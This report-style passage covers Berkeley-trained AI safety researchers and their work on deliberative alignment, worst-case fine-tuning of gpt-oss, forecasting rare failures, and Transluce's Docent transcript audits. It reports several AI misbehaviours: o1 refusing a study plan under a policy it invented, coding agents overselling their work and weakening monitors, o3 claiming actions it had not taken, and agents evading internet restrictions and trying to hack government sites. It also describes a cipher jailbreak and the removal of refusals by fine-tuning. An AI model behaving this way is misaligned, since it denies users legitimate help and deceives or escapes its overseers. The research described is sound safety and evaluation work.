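Developers usually teach a model what to refuse by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The model has to infer the written policy behind the ratings from these examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the announcement of a paper by Melody Guan, Wallace and others, describes a method that teaches the model the policy itself. The method depends on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

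The researchers begin with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. They give it prompts together with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy, and it reasons about the policy before answering. Another model, which can also see the policy, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and train the first model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules from memory. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy. The method is easy to repeat when the policy changes because nobody has to write example answers by hand.

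In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help hiding from the police and disguises the request with a simple cipher. The model decodes the message, recognises the attempt to trick it, considers the policy and refuses. Wei's paper had described this weakness the year before, in which models could understand unusual forms of a request that their safety training had not covered.

OpenAI used the method on o1, its first full reasoning model. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a long chain of thought. The scores below are the proportion of cases in which the model did the right thing.

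| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers to difficult harmful requests | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Obeys the system message when the user contradicts it | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| As a maths tutor, keeps the solution from a pupil who tries to trick it | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Keeps back a forbidden phrase when a developer's message tries to get it | 0.82 | 0.70 |

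The first two rows matter most together, because a model can become safer just by refusing more. o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and also refused slightly fewer harmless questions. It did worse than GPT-4o in the last row, and OpenAI reported that too. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment, since o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also designed and ran most of these tests itself.

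A model that reasons about rules can also make them up. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 100,000 answers from an early version of o1 for signs of deception, and it flagged 180. In 91 of these, or about one in 1,100 of all the answers checked, o1 had withheld information because of a policy it invented. It once refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating. Such answers are rare, but a product with millions of users could still produce many of them.

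Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, praised the method for everyday safety but said it would scare him as OpenAI's main approach to alignment. A model that follows written rules is only as safe as the rules, and he doubted that anyone could write down everything people would want from a very capable system. He also worried about using a model to judge the training of a similar model, because each round could further entrench an early mistake. People check the finished model, but they would probably catch only the kinds of mistake that other methods already catch.

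Mowshowitz was criticising a use that the paper's results do not cover. The results concern whether a model follows OpenAI's content policy, a much smaller matter than whether it has goals of its own. But he pointed out that people at OpenAI had talked about scaling the approach up to far more capable systems, and in that case the missing evidence matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, published in April 2026, traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model, the version that existed before the safety training.

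### What an attacker could make of an open model

Neither method protects a model that strangers can retrain. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI can block a ChatGPT user who misuses the service, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

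Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but those rates give little indication of how a model will behave after someone alters it. Wallace's team therefore took the role of an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computers.

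OpenAI measured risk against the level it calls High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged that o3, its leading reasoning model that spring, fell short of High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the team's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was strong on written knowledge but weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it scored below the human experts. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

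The extra training in hacking achieved little. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the team gave hints. The altered model usually failed for general reasons, such as giving up early or managing its time badly, and more practice in security did not fix those problems. These results were soon out of date. Within a year, the closed models that Carlini tested were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

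Wallace and colleagues did not give other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This supports their conclusion that the release would add only a little risk. They admitted a larger weakness in their reasoning. If every developer asks only whether a new model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any one release appearing responsible.

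OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the methods. The non-profit METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight of these as carried out and one, its request for clear criteria for the High level, as partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders could not check how close the model had come. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

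OpenAI released the models after its internal safety group concluded that even the altered version did not reach High. The study appeared at ICLR 2026.

### Jones at Anthropic

Wallace's team drew on Jones's doctoral research when they chose a comparison for gpt-oss. In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had shown that a person can combine several models to do harm even if each is safe when tested alone. One model may refuse a dangerous task but help with harmless-looking parts of it. Partly for this reason, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, as a stand-in for what a determined person could get out of the normal version.

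By then Jones had left for Anthropic. Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists him as a researcher there in April 2025. Two months earlier he was first author of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Erik Jones*, lists his co-authors on the paper, including Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan, who also appear in Burns's career.

The paper addresses how often a failure will occur, which his auditing method had left open. Suppose one request in a million leads a model to give dangerous help. A developer who tests 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the problem, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests from the public. Testing a billion requests before release would cost far too much.

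Jones and his colleagues proposed a forecast instead. They estimate the probability that the model will behave badly on each test request, even if it behaves well on most tries. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add requests. The rise follows a regular pattern, so they can extend it to more requests than they tested. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times more requests than the researchers used to make them.

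The method assumes that the test requests resemble what users will ask. That may be fair for ordinary customers, whose requests change slowly. It's less fair for attackers, who change their requests once they learn what works, so the forecast can complement a search for the worst case but not replace it.

Jones has continued in the same direction. dblp lists two papers from early 2026 with Jones as last author, often the supervisor's position. One is about whether a person can draw harmful abilities out of a model by fine-tuning it on the outputs of another model that has safeguards. The other is about testing a model's character, the values and manner its developers intend it to have. The listing does not give employers. Mrinank Sharma co-wrote both the fine-tuning paper and the 2025 forecasting paper, which is only weak evidence that Jones was still at Anthropic.

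### Wei and the Mathematical Olympiad

Wei finished his doctorate in 2023 and joined OpenAI, where he worked on reasoning models. He had some preparation for this from outside his safety research, as one of many co-authors of Cicero, a 2022 program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a system for planning moves. Noam Brown, a leading member of that project, also went to OpenAI. Wei's contact with Brown probably explains his move to reasoning models at least as well as his work on jailbreaks does.

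On 19 July 2025 Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. Like the contestants, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, and it worked without the internet or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems. Three former medallists graded the proofs independently, and the total was 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

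OpenAI had not entered the competition officially, so it arranged its own grading. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with grades from the competition's official coordinators, which made OpenAI's result easier to believe. Wei stressed that his team had improved general reinforcement learning methods and let the model think for much longer, rather than building a system only for Olympiad problems.

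Wei also recalled that in 2021, when he was a doctoral student, Steinhardt asked him to forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Burns had helped to create, and thought other people were too optimistic. His forecast underestimated progress in the area where he later became well known.

### When one team does both

Wallace co-leads OpenAI's Alignment Training team. By his own description, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, it covers "many research directions in safety, alignment, and capabilities". He led large parts of the safety work on o1 and helped with some of the capabilities work. He was the overall lead for safety on the next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and he helped build the training data for GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. He also works on distillation, which means training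 one model on the outputs of another, both to make efficient models and to stop competitors from using it to copy OpenAI's.

OpenAI treats combining safety research with product work as normal. In an advertisement for a researcher in alignment oversight, it asks for people who "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals". According to another advertisement, its alignment science team publishes research and builds promising techniques into the models the company sells.

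The distinction between safety and capabilities research still works for some individual results. The instruction hierarchy made a model harder to hijack and barely changed its general test scores, so it is clearly safety research. Wei's Olympiad result improved a model's reasoning but did not directly make it safer. Deliberative alignment is harder to classify because it works only with a model that can reason well. Wei's capability work and Wallace's safety work therefore depend on the same kind of progress, and OpenAI presented the method as an example of how better capabilities can improve safety.

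Hendrycks would probably be unimpressed by deliberative alignment. His organisation, CAIS, avoids safety gains that come from making models more capable in general, since companies will pursue those gains anyway. But deliberative alignment starts with a capable reasoning model that has had no safety training, which the researchers add because they do not expect the model to follow the policy by itself. Greater ability made the method possible, but somebody still had to invent it and devote computing power to it. CAIS's rule is more useful for deciding what a small non-profit should work on than for judging whether a company's researcher is doing safety work.

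Wallace's work also helps OpenAI sell and release its models. Few customers would trust an email assistant that any stranger could take over, and the worst-case study contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Anyone who thinks the companies are moving too fast can count this against him. But the same kind of testing can slow a company down. Alex Heath, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported in 2026 that OpenAI had paused training its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because its unreleased models showed signs of misalignment. It is not public whether Wallace had any part in that decision.

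Of the three, Jones best fits the label of safety researcher. He said in 2022 that he wanted to make AI systems reliable, and he has published work toward that aim at both Berkeley and Anthropic. Wallace had always done some safety research and some other work. Most of Wei's research before *Jailbroken* was about algorithms and decisions, so his change of subject looks less abrupt than it would from that paper alone. The three had similar training in finding out how models fail, but their interests differed before any company employed them full-time.

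## Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce, an adviser who built an evaluation non-profit

Jacob Steinhardt worked with Hendrycks, Burns, Jones and Wei at Berkeley, and most of them left for AI companies. In 2024, while remaining a professor, he co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that tests those companies' models and builds tools for other testers.

### From Stanford to Berkeley

Steinhardt studied at MIT as an undergraduate and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang, a specialist in language models. In June 2016, while still a student, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. His co-authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain; Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

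"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Steinhardt wrote with five co-authors in 2016, describes accidents that researchers could study with the systems they already had. Much of the public argument about AI risk at that time concerned hypothetical machines far smarter than people. The paper illustrates the accidents with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might stop looking for mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from occasional advice (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that are harmless in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

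The paper mostly categorized and explained these problems and left the solutions to others. Steinhardt's Berkeley group did a lot of work on distributional shift and reward hacking. Transluce's work is closest to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking everything it does is impractical.

Transluce credits Steinhardt with writing the 2016 paper and designing MMLU in its appeal to donors, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*. Both descriptions are generous, since he was third of six authors on the paper and Hendrycks led MMLU.

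After Stanford he was a postdoctoral researcher at OpenAI. SCAI also lists a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Lessie lists a post as technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, but the site assembles its profiles automatically, so this is weak evidence on its own. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019.

### How Docent reads transcripts

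Steinhardt started Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT with a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences. They launched it in October 2024 with a letter and three tools. One tool wrote descriptions of what individual units in a neural network respond to, and another let people inspect a model's internal activity. The third used AI agents to search for prompts that provoke a chosen behaviour. This third tool had the same aim as the automated auditing that Jones had worked on with Steinhardt at Berkeley.

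Transluce released Docent, its most widely used tool, in March 2025. Docent deals with a weakness of benchmarks for AI agents. The score shows how many tasks an agent completed, but not whether it completed them honestly or why it failed the others. The answers are in the transcripts, which record every command the agent gave, every result and often the agent's reasoning. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a benchmark produces hundreds of transcripts.

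Docent uses language models to do most of the reading. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes the current procedure:

1. A researcher asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether any agents cheated. A coding assistant turns the question into a short program.
2. The program's query steps search a database of transcripts and pick out the relevant ones, for example all the successful attempts.
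3. Its reading steps send each of these transcripts to a language model with written instructions. The model returns a judgement in a fixed format and cites the passages that support it.
4. The researcher approves or changes the plan before the model reads anything, and afterwards checks the cited passages.

In a demonstration, Transluce used Docent to have GPT-5.5 rate 200 successful attempts at SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. Finding such signs took about 15 minutes.

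People may disagree about what counts as a loosely defined behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Docent therefore helps the researcher first turn a loose description into a rubric, a detailed set of rules that a model can apply consistently to every transcript.

Transluce added the approval step because coding assistants make mistakes that do not appear in the final answer, such as misreading the data or picking examples that suit a neat story. Citations help a person catch false accusations, but not cheating that the reading model overlooked and therefore did not cite. To estimate how much the model misses, someone still has to read a sample of the transcripts it passed as clean.

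Some of the failures Docent finds come from the test set-up rather than the model's ability. On InterCode, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-4o kept trying to use software packages that the testers had not installed. Adding the packages raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Evaluators use such exercises to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, so a faulty set-up can make a model look safer than it is.

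### A benchmark gap that came from a time limit

Docent's most instructive published result concerns two OpenAI coding models on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On the public leaderboard, the newer GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% and the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%. A customer would naturally conclude that the newer model was worse.

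The Docent team reran the benchmark and found a larger gap in the same direction, 11.4 percentage points. They then looked for tasks that one model had failed and the other had solved. For each of more than 100 such pairs, a language model compared the two transcripts and wrote a short explanation of the failure. Docent summarised these explanations, and the team checked the resulting idea by counting.

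The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. It tended to start long jobs that the benchmark cut off, such as training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. The older model more often made engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher (Transluce, *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent*, 2026).

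The time limits probably explain the lower score, but the 7-point lead is weaker evidence that the newer model is better. Leaving out every task with a timeout also removes most of the long jobs, and the remaining tasks may suit the newer model. Running the benchmark again with more time would be a more direct test. Speed matters to some customers, so a timeout can be a real failure, but the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a limit, so the model could not account for it by choosing a quicker method.

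Docent can also measure behaviour outside benchmarks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. She and the Docent team looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. An agent evades monitoring when it weakens the checks on its work without permission.

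A language model judged each session with a rubric that the team had refined to avoid false alarms in the severe cases. Behaviour counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

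Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behaviour, which is true only of the public dataset. Across both datasets, the rate is closer to 1%. The difference between the datasets is hard to interpret because the users, tasks and models all differed. Either rate would mean a great many incidents, given how much code agents now write.

### Work for companies and governments

Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions that it had not. Anthropic used Docent in the safety analysis of Claude 4. Transluce says that by the end of 2025 it was a contractor to the European Union's AI Office and more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Google DeepMind, METR and the hedge fund Bridgewater. It made these claims while raising money, but the named users could easily contradict them.

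The US government centre CAISI has adopted the general method too. It built its own AI tools for reading transcripts and used them to find and fix cheating in its evaluations, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

In September 2026 Transluce published an investigation that no company had commissioned, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), including Steinhardt, examined public records from a web security service and found signs that AI agents had used it to get around restrictions on their internet access. The agents had also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government site. The team linked some of the activity to groups of agents that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI. A week later they described two failed attempts to hack government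 sites in the United States and Canada. They found no case in those records of an agent obtaining anything private.

Less than two months after that, OpenAI agreed to let Transluce staff work inside the company for six weeks, starting in early December. They will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. They will see some of its models' raw reasoning and at least one unreleased model.

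Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing. It can screen the staff that Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce has the final word on its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

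The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused, which can reduce the harm from the other terms. It may also tell the public if the removals significantly affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, though they have not settled the details. That prospect gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

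### Why a non-profit

In their launch letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote that "Companies building AI systems cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because safety can conflict with commercial priorities. They wanted the tools for testing models to be open so that outside experts could find faults in the tools. They planned to try the tools on freely available models before working with the companies.

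That argument explains why Steinhardt did not build Docent at a company, but not why he had a new organisation build it instead of his university group, since a professor is also independent of the companies. The letter does not discuss universities, so the reasons have to be inferred from how Transluce spends its money.

Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million in its late 2025 appeal. It planned to spend about 60% on expanding existing research by hiring engineers, increasing the computing budget tenfold and setting up an infrastructure team. A Berkeley group consists mainly of doctoral students, who have classes to take and need publishable results for a dissertation. Keeping a product running for 25 organisations would help with neither. Transluce can hire people to do this full-time, and it says it competes with the leading AI companies for them.

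Speed probably mattered as well. A company may give outsiders only a few weeks to test a model before its release, and a student with exams or teaching cannot always make time at short notice. A small organisation can also sign a contract, send staff to work in a company's offices and apply one conflict-of-interest policy to all of them.

The independence is harder to secure. A university pays its professors whatever they publish, whereas Transluce has to raise the money for its salaries.

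### Who pays for it

Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that also supported Steinhardt's research at Berkeley, and Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that backs new safety organisations. But a large part of its money comes from employees of the companies it tests. In 2025 Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026. These were all personal donations without conditions. The companies themselves paid nothing, and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations as of that update.

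The policy forbids any funding that gives a donor control over what Transluce publishes. Staff cannot evaluate a company if they work for it, or if they or their spouse have a significant financial interest in it. Transluce may still evaluate Anthropic, provided it discloses the donations alongside its results.

Employees' gifts are not gifts from their employer, and some employees may give because they want somebody outside to check its work. But donors can stop giving, and an organisation that depends on them for more than a third of its revenue can guess which findings might upset them without being told. The risk also depends on the number of donors, which the policy does not disclose. Losing one donor could mean redundancies if there are three, but would hardly matter if there are two hundred. The figures also count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would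 not include a gift from someone who had just left Anthropic with very valuable shares.

Transluce's investigation of OpenAI's agents is some evidence that it will publish things its donors' employers dislike. It is weaker evidence that Transluce would do so with Anthropic, whose employees gave five times as much as OpenAI's.

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that test AI systems. In September 2026 the forum published a letter, with more than 200 signatories, that called on the leading companies to accept outside evaluators on their premises and to choose "meaningfully independent" ones. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) responds with the broader criticism that many of the forum's members have close ties to industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good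 with the money available and has spent heavily on AI safety. He notes, for example, that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

That example shows two evaluators being close to each other, which is less worrying than an evaluator being close to a company. Few people know how to test the most capable models, so some overlap is hard to avoid. Transluce's own donation figures are better evidence for his case than the overlapping names.

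The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose who tests them. Its funding could replace donations from company employees. The body would not be enough on its own, since the terms of the OpenAI pilot show that a company can limit an evaluator by controlling access, even without paying it.

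### Who joined, and what became of the Berkeley group

None of the six former students whose careers this report follows appears to have joined Transluce. The staff whose backgrounds are public came from elsewhere. Neil Chowdhury, a founding team member, had worked on safety at OpenAI, according to his profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Daniel Johnson did his doctoral research at the University of Toronto. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance, previously led CAISI, according to Transluce. The organisation's clearest link to Steinhardt's earlier career is Liang, his doctoral adviser, who now advises Transluce.

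Hendrycks is the only graduate who clearly leads evaluation work outside the companies, through the benchmarks CAIS produces. Burns would have been another if his time at CAISI had been longer than four days. Carlini and Jones do similar testing, but they work for a company whose models they test.

Steinhardt still ran his research group at Berkeley at the end of 2025, according to Transluce, and his MATS profile lists him as both a professor and chief executive. It is unclear how he divides his time or whether he has taken on fewer doctoral students since 2024. He has kept doing research himself, as an author of both of Transluce's September 2026 reports on rogue agents.

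## How the students were supervised and what they practised

The six former Berkeley students all spent part of their doctorates studying how machine learning models fail, but they had different advisers and started from different concerns. The table compares them with Steinhardt, who did his doctorate at Stanford.

| Person | Department | Advisers | Main doctoral research | First job afterwards | Latest public role | Worried about AI catastrophe before the doctorate? |
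|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | EECS | Steinhardt, Song | Benchmarks and robustness | Director, CAIS | Executive director, CAIS | Yes, by his own account |
| Collin Burns | Probably EECS; probably no degree | Steinhardt, Klein | Reading true answers from a model's activations | OpenAI | None since CAISI, April 2026 | Unclear |
| Nicholas Carlini | EECS | Wagner | Breaking defences against altered inputs | Google Brain | Anthropic | No |
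| Eric Wallace | Probably EECS | Klein, Song | Attacks on language models | OpenAI | OpenAI, co-leads Alignment Training | No public sign |
| Erik Jones | EECS | Steinhardt | Automated search for failures | Anthropic | Anthropic, 2025 | Unclear |
| Alexander Wei | EECS | Haghtalab, Steinhardt, Jordan | Algorithms and economics, later jailbreaks | OpenAI | OpenAI, 2025 | No public sign |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Computer science, Stanford | Liang | Learning from corrupted data | Researcher, OpenAI | Chief executive, Transluce; Berkeley professor | Unclear, but he knew people who were |

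The last column relies on public statements, so "no public sign" means only that nobody seems to have recorded such a worry. Steinhardt's entry is based on his early contacts. In 2012, around when he started at Stanford, he co-founded SPARC, a summer programme in rational thinking for students. His four co-founders included Paul Christiano, and the Future of Life Institute describes the group as AI researchers and safety advocates. Helping to found a summer school is weak evidence of what Steinhardt himself feared.

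### What the advisers and students wrote about research

Doctoral supervision happens mostly in private meetings, and few of the people involved have described it. Hendrycks's dissertation has no acknowledgements. In his dissertation, Carlini thanked Wagner for mentoring him as an undergraduate and a graduate student. He also thanked two colleagues, Brad Miller and Alex Kantchelian, for discussions of machine learning, so he probably learned part of the subject from them.

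Steinhardt and Carlini have both published advice on how to do research. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) reported that he had once made little progress for more than a year. After he changed the order in which he did tasks, he finished a project about every four months, though he said other changes had also helped.

Steinhardt decided to start projects with the step that gives the most information per hour about whether the project will succeed. He used to do the easy parts first, then find that the hard part could not work and have to throw the easy work away. Starting with the hardest part is not quite right either, because a task can feel hard when it is merely long.

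Suppose a project needs two steps. One is a one-day test with a 50% chance of ending the project. The other is a ten-day job, such as preparing a dataset, with a 95% chance of success. The project has a 47.5% chance of succeeding in either order, but the average time spent on it is very different:

test first: 1 + (0.5 × 10) = 6 days

ten-day job first: 10 + (0.95 × 1) = 10.95 days

A researcher who runs the test first saves almost five days per project on average and could try nearly twice as many ideas in a year.

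For projects with many steps, Steinhardt calculated a failure rate for each. He assumed that fatal problems turn up at a steady rate, λ, while somebody works on a step. The chance of working for T days without meeting one is then e^(−λT). If p is the step's chance of success, then p = e^(−λT), and therefore

λ = ln(1/p) ÷ T

The researcher does the steps with the highest rate λ first, so here the one-day test, at 0.69 per day, comes before the ten-day job, at 0.005 per day.

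Ordering tasks is harder when their rates are close. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the researcher learns the result only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting with the hard one. If the researcher can discover a failure at any moment, as the formula assumes, starting with the hard task is slightly better. Steinhardt thought that both assumptions were somewhat wrong and that nobody could estimate the probabilities precisely, so he sorted tasks into rough groups.

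Researchers can often shorten the risky step as well. Before spending weeks on a large dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. They can also measure a ceiling by replacing a difficult part of the system with a version given an unfair advantage, such as the correct answers. If that version does badly, the real one is not worth building. Burns measured ceilings in his main papers at Berkeley and OpenAI by training a probe or a model on the correct answers. This fits Steinhardt's advice, but many machine learning researchers do the same.

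Steinhardt also insisted that a failed experiment rules out only one version of an idea, out of perhaps a thousand, and he wanted to know why it had failed before trying the next. He had once spent months on several approaches before seeing that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out from his results after a couple of weeks.

He wrote the essay before he joined the Berkeley faculty, so it shows his earlier habits and only indirectly what he told his students. A more direct clue is that in 2021 he asked Wei to forecast progress in AI mathematics four years ahead. The essay recommends the same exercise on a small scale, in which researchers estimate how long each task will take, record how long it took, and learn from the difference.

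Carlini (2026) gave similar advice in *How to win a best paper award*. He starts with the sub-problem most likely to fail, and he begins about five times as many papers as he finishes. Before doing any research, he often writes the best conclusion he could hope for, and he drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results.

Taken literally, Carlini's rule ignores time. It would put a ten-day task with a 60% chance of failure before a one-hour test with a 40% chance, and Steinhardt's rule would reverse that order. The difference mostly disappears in practice, because Carlini also tells researchers to build a small prototype first, which shortens the risky part.

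Carlini left Berkeley the year before Steinhardt arrived, so he cannot have learned this from Steinhardt as a student. Carlini compared it to the start-up advice to "fail fast", so the idea was common well beyond one research group.

Steinhardt's essay is mainly about how to carry out a project, while Carlini wrote at least as much about choosing one. Carlini considers good taste in problems the most important skill a researcher can have, and thinks that excellent doctoral advisers have learned to teach it but he has not. Carlini (2024) described how he chose his own projects in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, whose dates include his last years as a student. He wrote down every idea for a paper in a single text file, and when he needed a project, he skimmed the file and picked the most interesting idea.

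He was also willing to abandon what he had chosen. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, he dropped his other work, which he later could not remember, to study language models.

### Shared practices

Four of the six students had advisers from more than one field. The benefit is clearest for Wallace, who became known for security attacks on language models and was advised by Klein, who works on language, and Song, who works on security. Hendrycks's committee was broader still, as it included Niko Kolodny, a Berkeley philosopher, as well as Dietterich. One chapter of Hendrycks's dissertation tests whether models can represent five ethical traditions, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Carlini and Jones each seem to have had only one adviser. Part of the pattern may be administrative, because EECS rules encouraged joint supervision for students whose professors were based outside EECS.

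Most of the students wrote short experimental papers. Wei is the clearest exception, since much of his early research was mathematical. Carlini advises that a paper should advance exactly one idea and that every experiment should support it. Such a paper can still take a lot of work, and he has spent several hours on an experiment just to change a "sometimes" to a "usually". Machine learning conferences everywhere publish short experimental papers, so the students' habit is weak evidence of a distinct Berkeley approach.

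The students more often shared an interest in how researchers test their claims. Hendrycks built tests before he designed methods. When he and Gimpel began studying how models handle unfamiliar inputs in 2016, suitable test data didn't exist, so they reused datasets that researchers already knew from other tasks. For ImageNet-C, he and Dietterich fixed the types of image damage in advance so that nobody could report only the ones that suited their method, and they included many types to make the benchmark harder to game.

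Carlini's attacks served a similar purpose, because designers could no longer rely on their own tests of their defences. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so scores are easy to compare, but developers can prepare for the test. An attacker adapts the questions to each model, which makes the test harder but takes an expert's time for every defence and gives no simple ranking. Jones's automated search falls between the two, because the program adapts its prompts to the model and other people can run it.

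In his main Berkeley paper, Burns proposed a method rather than a benchmark or an attack. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a weakness in it, much as Carlini had found weaknesses in other people's defences.

After breaking 14 defences in his dissertation, Carlini also designed a defence, a malware classifier that an attacker could not fool by adding harmless behaviour to a malicious program. An ordinary neural network caught fewer than 10% of malicious programs once the attacker had added three harmless file accesses. Carlini's classifier could not be fooled this way, but it caught only 33% of malware when he allowed it to flag 1% of harmless programs by mistake. An attacker who could change or remove existing behaviour might still fool it.

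There is less evidence that internships mattered. OpenAI hired Wallace, but USENIX does not list it among the places from his student years. Joint papers may have been as useful to him as internships. His co-authors on the 2021 study of GPT-2's training data included Carlini at Google and Tom Brown, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Wei also had a co-author who moved to OpenAI, Noam Brown of the Diplomacy project. There is little public evidence that internships led to jobs for Carlini, Burns or Jones.

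### Undergraduates as authors

Undergraduates and master's students at Berkeley could become authors on major papers. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, has eight authors, seven of them at Berkeley. The third author, Saurav Kadavath, had already written a 2019 paper with Hendrycks, Mazeika and Song on making image models more robust.

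Kadavath was probably an undergraduate when he worked on the 2019 paper. According to *Saurav Kadavath*, a profile on LLMpeople, which compiles careers from public records, he started a master's degree at Berkeley after that paper and then joined Anthropic as a researcher. Such sites make mistakes, but his publications confirm that he worked at Anthropic. In 2022 he was first author of an Anthropic study of whether language models can tell which of their own answers are right. The researchers tested this partly on MMLU.

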